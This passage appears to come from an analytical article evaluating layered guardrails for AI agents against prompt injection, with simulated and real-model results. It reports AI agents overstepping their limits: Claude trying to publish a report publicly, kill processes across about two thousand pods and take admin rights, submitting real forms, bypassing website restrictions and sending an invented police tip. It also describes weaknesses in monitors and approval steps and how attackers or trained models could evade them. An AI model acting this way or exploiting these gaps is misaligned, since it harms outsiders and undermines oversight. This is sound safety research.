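Most of the study is a simulation. The tools and monitors are working code, but formulas stand in for the model and the human reviewer. The simulated adaptive attacker gets up to 25 attempts, remembers what failed and varies the arguments. In the worst case the model is fully compromised, which means that it always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in the library. Harm is the severity of the worst action in a run, from 0 to 10, averaged over runs:

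| Defence | Adaptive attacker succeeds | Compromised model succeeds | Compromised model takes a severe action | Average harm, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Warning in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked outside text and a detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 85% | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 31% | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
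| Task-bound monitor | 8% | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound monitor, marked text and a detector | 8% | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound monitor and approval of severe actions | 8% | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound monitor, approval and data tracking | 3% | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Approval and data tracking, no monitor | 64% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

Requiring a reviewer to approve severe actions added nothing to the task-bound monitor, which had already blocked every severe call. Approval became useful only when data tracking sent the reviewer minor actions that the monitor permits, such as writing a report. This cut average harm by 62% and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task.

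Without a monitor, approval failed against the compromised model because it kept sending requests until the reviewer made a mistake. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of runs. Automatically refusing requests after the first in each run reduced severe actions from 100% to 17.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 99.5% to 95.4%.

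Aljumaily and colleagues also removed rules at random from the task-bound monitor. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 with the monitor alone, and from 0.27 to 0.80 with approval and data tracking behind it. The extra layers partly compensated for the missing rules. When data tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69, the same level as with the monitor alone, so the failure removed the benefit of the extra layers but added no further harm.

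The layers could depend on each other when the rules were weaker. The team tried using data tracking to choose which actions a person should review, and raised the threshold for all other approvals to save the reviewer's time. When tracking failed, severe actions rose from 1.7% to 7.7% of runs.

These figures depend on assumptions about how each defence behaves. The 100% success rates of attacks against prompts and detectors are partly due to the assumption that these defences weaken with each attempt. The reviewer is assumed to catch 90% of bad requests at first, then fewer according to a fixed formula. The task-bound monitor permits exactly what the judging program counts as authorised, so some of its success comes from how the test was set up. A real office would have to write those permissions itself and would get some wrong.

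### The same defences with real models

The team then replaced the simulated model with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each defence faced 156 fixed attacks per model. The first percentage in each cell shows how often the model proposed the attacker's call, and the second shows how often the attacker's goal was achieved:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
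|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 66% | 86% / 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 65% | 55% / 55% |
| Marked outside text and a detector | 12% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% / 42% | 88% / 67% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 67% / 9% | 81% / 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% / 1% | 84% / 8% |
| Task-bound monitor, marked text and a detector | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The detector did much better here than in the simulation. On the larger model it stopped every attack, although an attacker who adapted to it might get through. On the smaller model, Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that an attacker with ten attempts would beat the detector 38% of the time and the task-bound monitor 8%.

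With the full combination, no attack succeeded against either model. The larger model still finished every ordinary task, but the smaller one finished only 44%, compared with 71% with the monitor alone and 50% with no defence. The monitor helped the smaller model because, with no defence, that model took unauthorised actions in 40% of ordinary runs, even without an attacker.

Nobody has tested the approval or data-tracking layers with a real model. Tests on two small models from 2024 also can't establish how often a frontier model would propose the tool call an attacker wants.

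### What training adds behind a strong guardrail

When the task-bound monitor was used alone, 14 attacks got past it, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All came from the same task, in which planted text made the agent write a false statement into a report on equipment pressure. The monitor permitted the write because the user had asked for a report. This was the only attack that could succeed with the monitor in place, and how often it succeeded depended on the model.

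For harm of this kind, the second and third factors are both 1. The same is true of the price increase that the office assistant left out of its summary. Unless a person checks the result, almost all the protection against harm from permitted actions has to come from the model's judgement.

When a guardrail applies but is imperfect, training reduces the number of harmful calls it has to catch. A model that proposes a tenth as many harmful calls causes about a tenth as much harm with the same guardrail, provided the remaining calls are no harder to catch. It also sends people fewer approval requests, which can make them less likely to approve out of habit.

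Training also affects what the agent does after a refusal. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode blocked Claude:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors.
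- When somebody asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

After each block, Claude found a safer way or asked the user. A model that habitually works around restrictions might have looked for another public site. The same block would then have been less effective, because the check would have had to catch a second and a third attempt too.

### The dispute over cutting internet access

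In October 2026 Anthropic relied on the environment while it worked on the other factors. It extended a ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations after its models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on public websites. Previously the ban had covered only cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. According to Search Engine Journal, it will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

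The argument for putting containment first is that it works immediately, whatever caused the behaviour. Retraining takes time, and Anthropic's tests before release had failed to warn it about worse misconduct. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports the company's view that alignment training alone may not be enough, so restricted access, several layers of safeguards and continuous monitoring are necessary. The tests also harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. When Claude sent its invented homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, only the department's own spam filter stopped it.

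Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, objected that models have to be aligned at some point to be useful. The objection is strongest for products, such as an agent that books travel. The agent has to submit real forms, and the access that lets it make a correct booking also lets it make a wrong one. Anthropic announced no change to customers' web access in its report, so customers' agents still depend on the model's judgement and whatever checks surround it.

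Testing offline also has drawbacks. Public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default, and a copy of a website may lack the broken pages and exposed tokens that led Claude to misbehave. A developer could then get clean results because the tests no longer contain the situations that cause trouble.

The ban still seems right for Anthropic's internal tests, since a test rarely needs to put strangers at risk and the company is repairing its training at the same time. But the ban doesn't answer Von Arx's objection, because the model will eventually have to behave well with real access. Anthropic will then need better evidence than it has published so far. Its new blocking measures stopped every case in the report, but it tested them on cases it already knew about.

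### Counting blocked attempts

As in the simulated bank tests, counting only successful harm can hide a model's bad tendency. In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the model proposed the attacker's call 84% of the time, but the attacker succeeded only 8% of the time with the task-bound monitor in place.

An agent's tendency to propose harmful calls matters when the guardrail fails. Suppose an office handles 10,000 tasks a year and its guardrail lets through 1 in 1,000 harmful calls. One agent proposes a harmful call in 1 task out of 100, and another in 1 out of 10,000. The office will probably see no harm from either in the first year, since even the worse agent has about a 90% chance of a clean record. Suppose an update then disables the guardrail for a month. The worse agent will cause about eight harmful incidents, and the better one will probably cause none. The office could have seen this difference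 in advance by counting blocked attempts, which number about 100 a year for the worse agent and about one for the better.

A count of refusals isn't enough to judge a guardrail, because some refusals are false alarms. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by auto mode, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. The classifier may be effective, but false alarms alone could produce a similar number. At the false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call that Anthropic measured in March, a session of 25 harmless calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one refusal. Somebody has to review a sample of the refusals to find out how many were justified.

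It also helps to count the attempts stopped by each layer separately. If the network gateway refuses a connection to an unknown server, the rules and the reviewer have already let the call through, so it won't appear in a log of the reviewer's refusals. Repeated attempts in one run should be linked, so that twenty attempts by one agent don't look like twenty separate failures. Each count should appear with the number of runs, because an increase in runs can raise the count even if the model hasn't become worse.

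Counting afterwards from stored records is less reliable. Anthropic discovered the invented police tip of 18 July on 28 September, 72 days later. Its first search for break-ins during cybersecurity tests also missed an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent for this search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search overlooked a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access, and the company found them only while collecting records to share with METR. The wider search that followed looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, instead of relying on a list of runs believed to have had it.

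If a developer rewards a model for triggering the guardrail less often, the model may learn to attempt forbidden actions in ways the guardrail doesn't recognise. The same risk applies to any monitor used in training.
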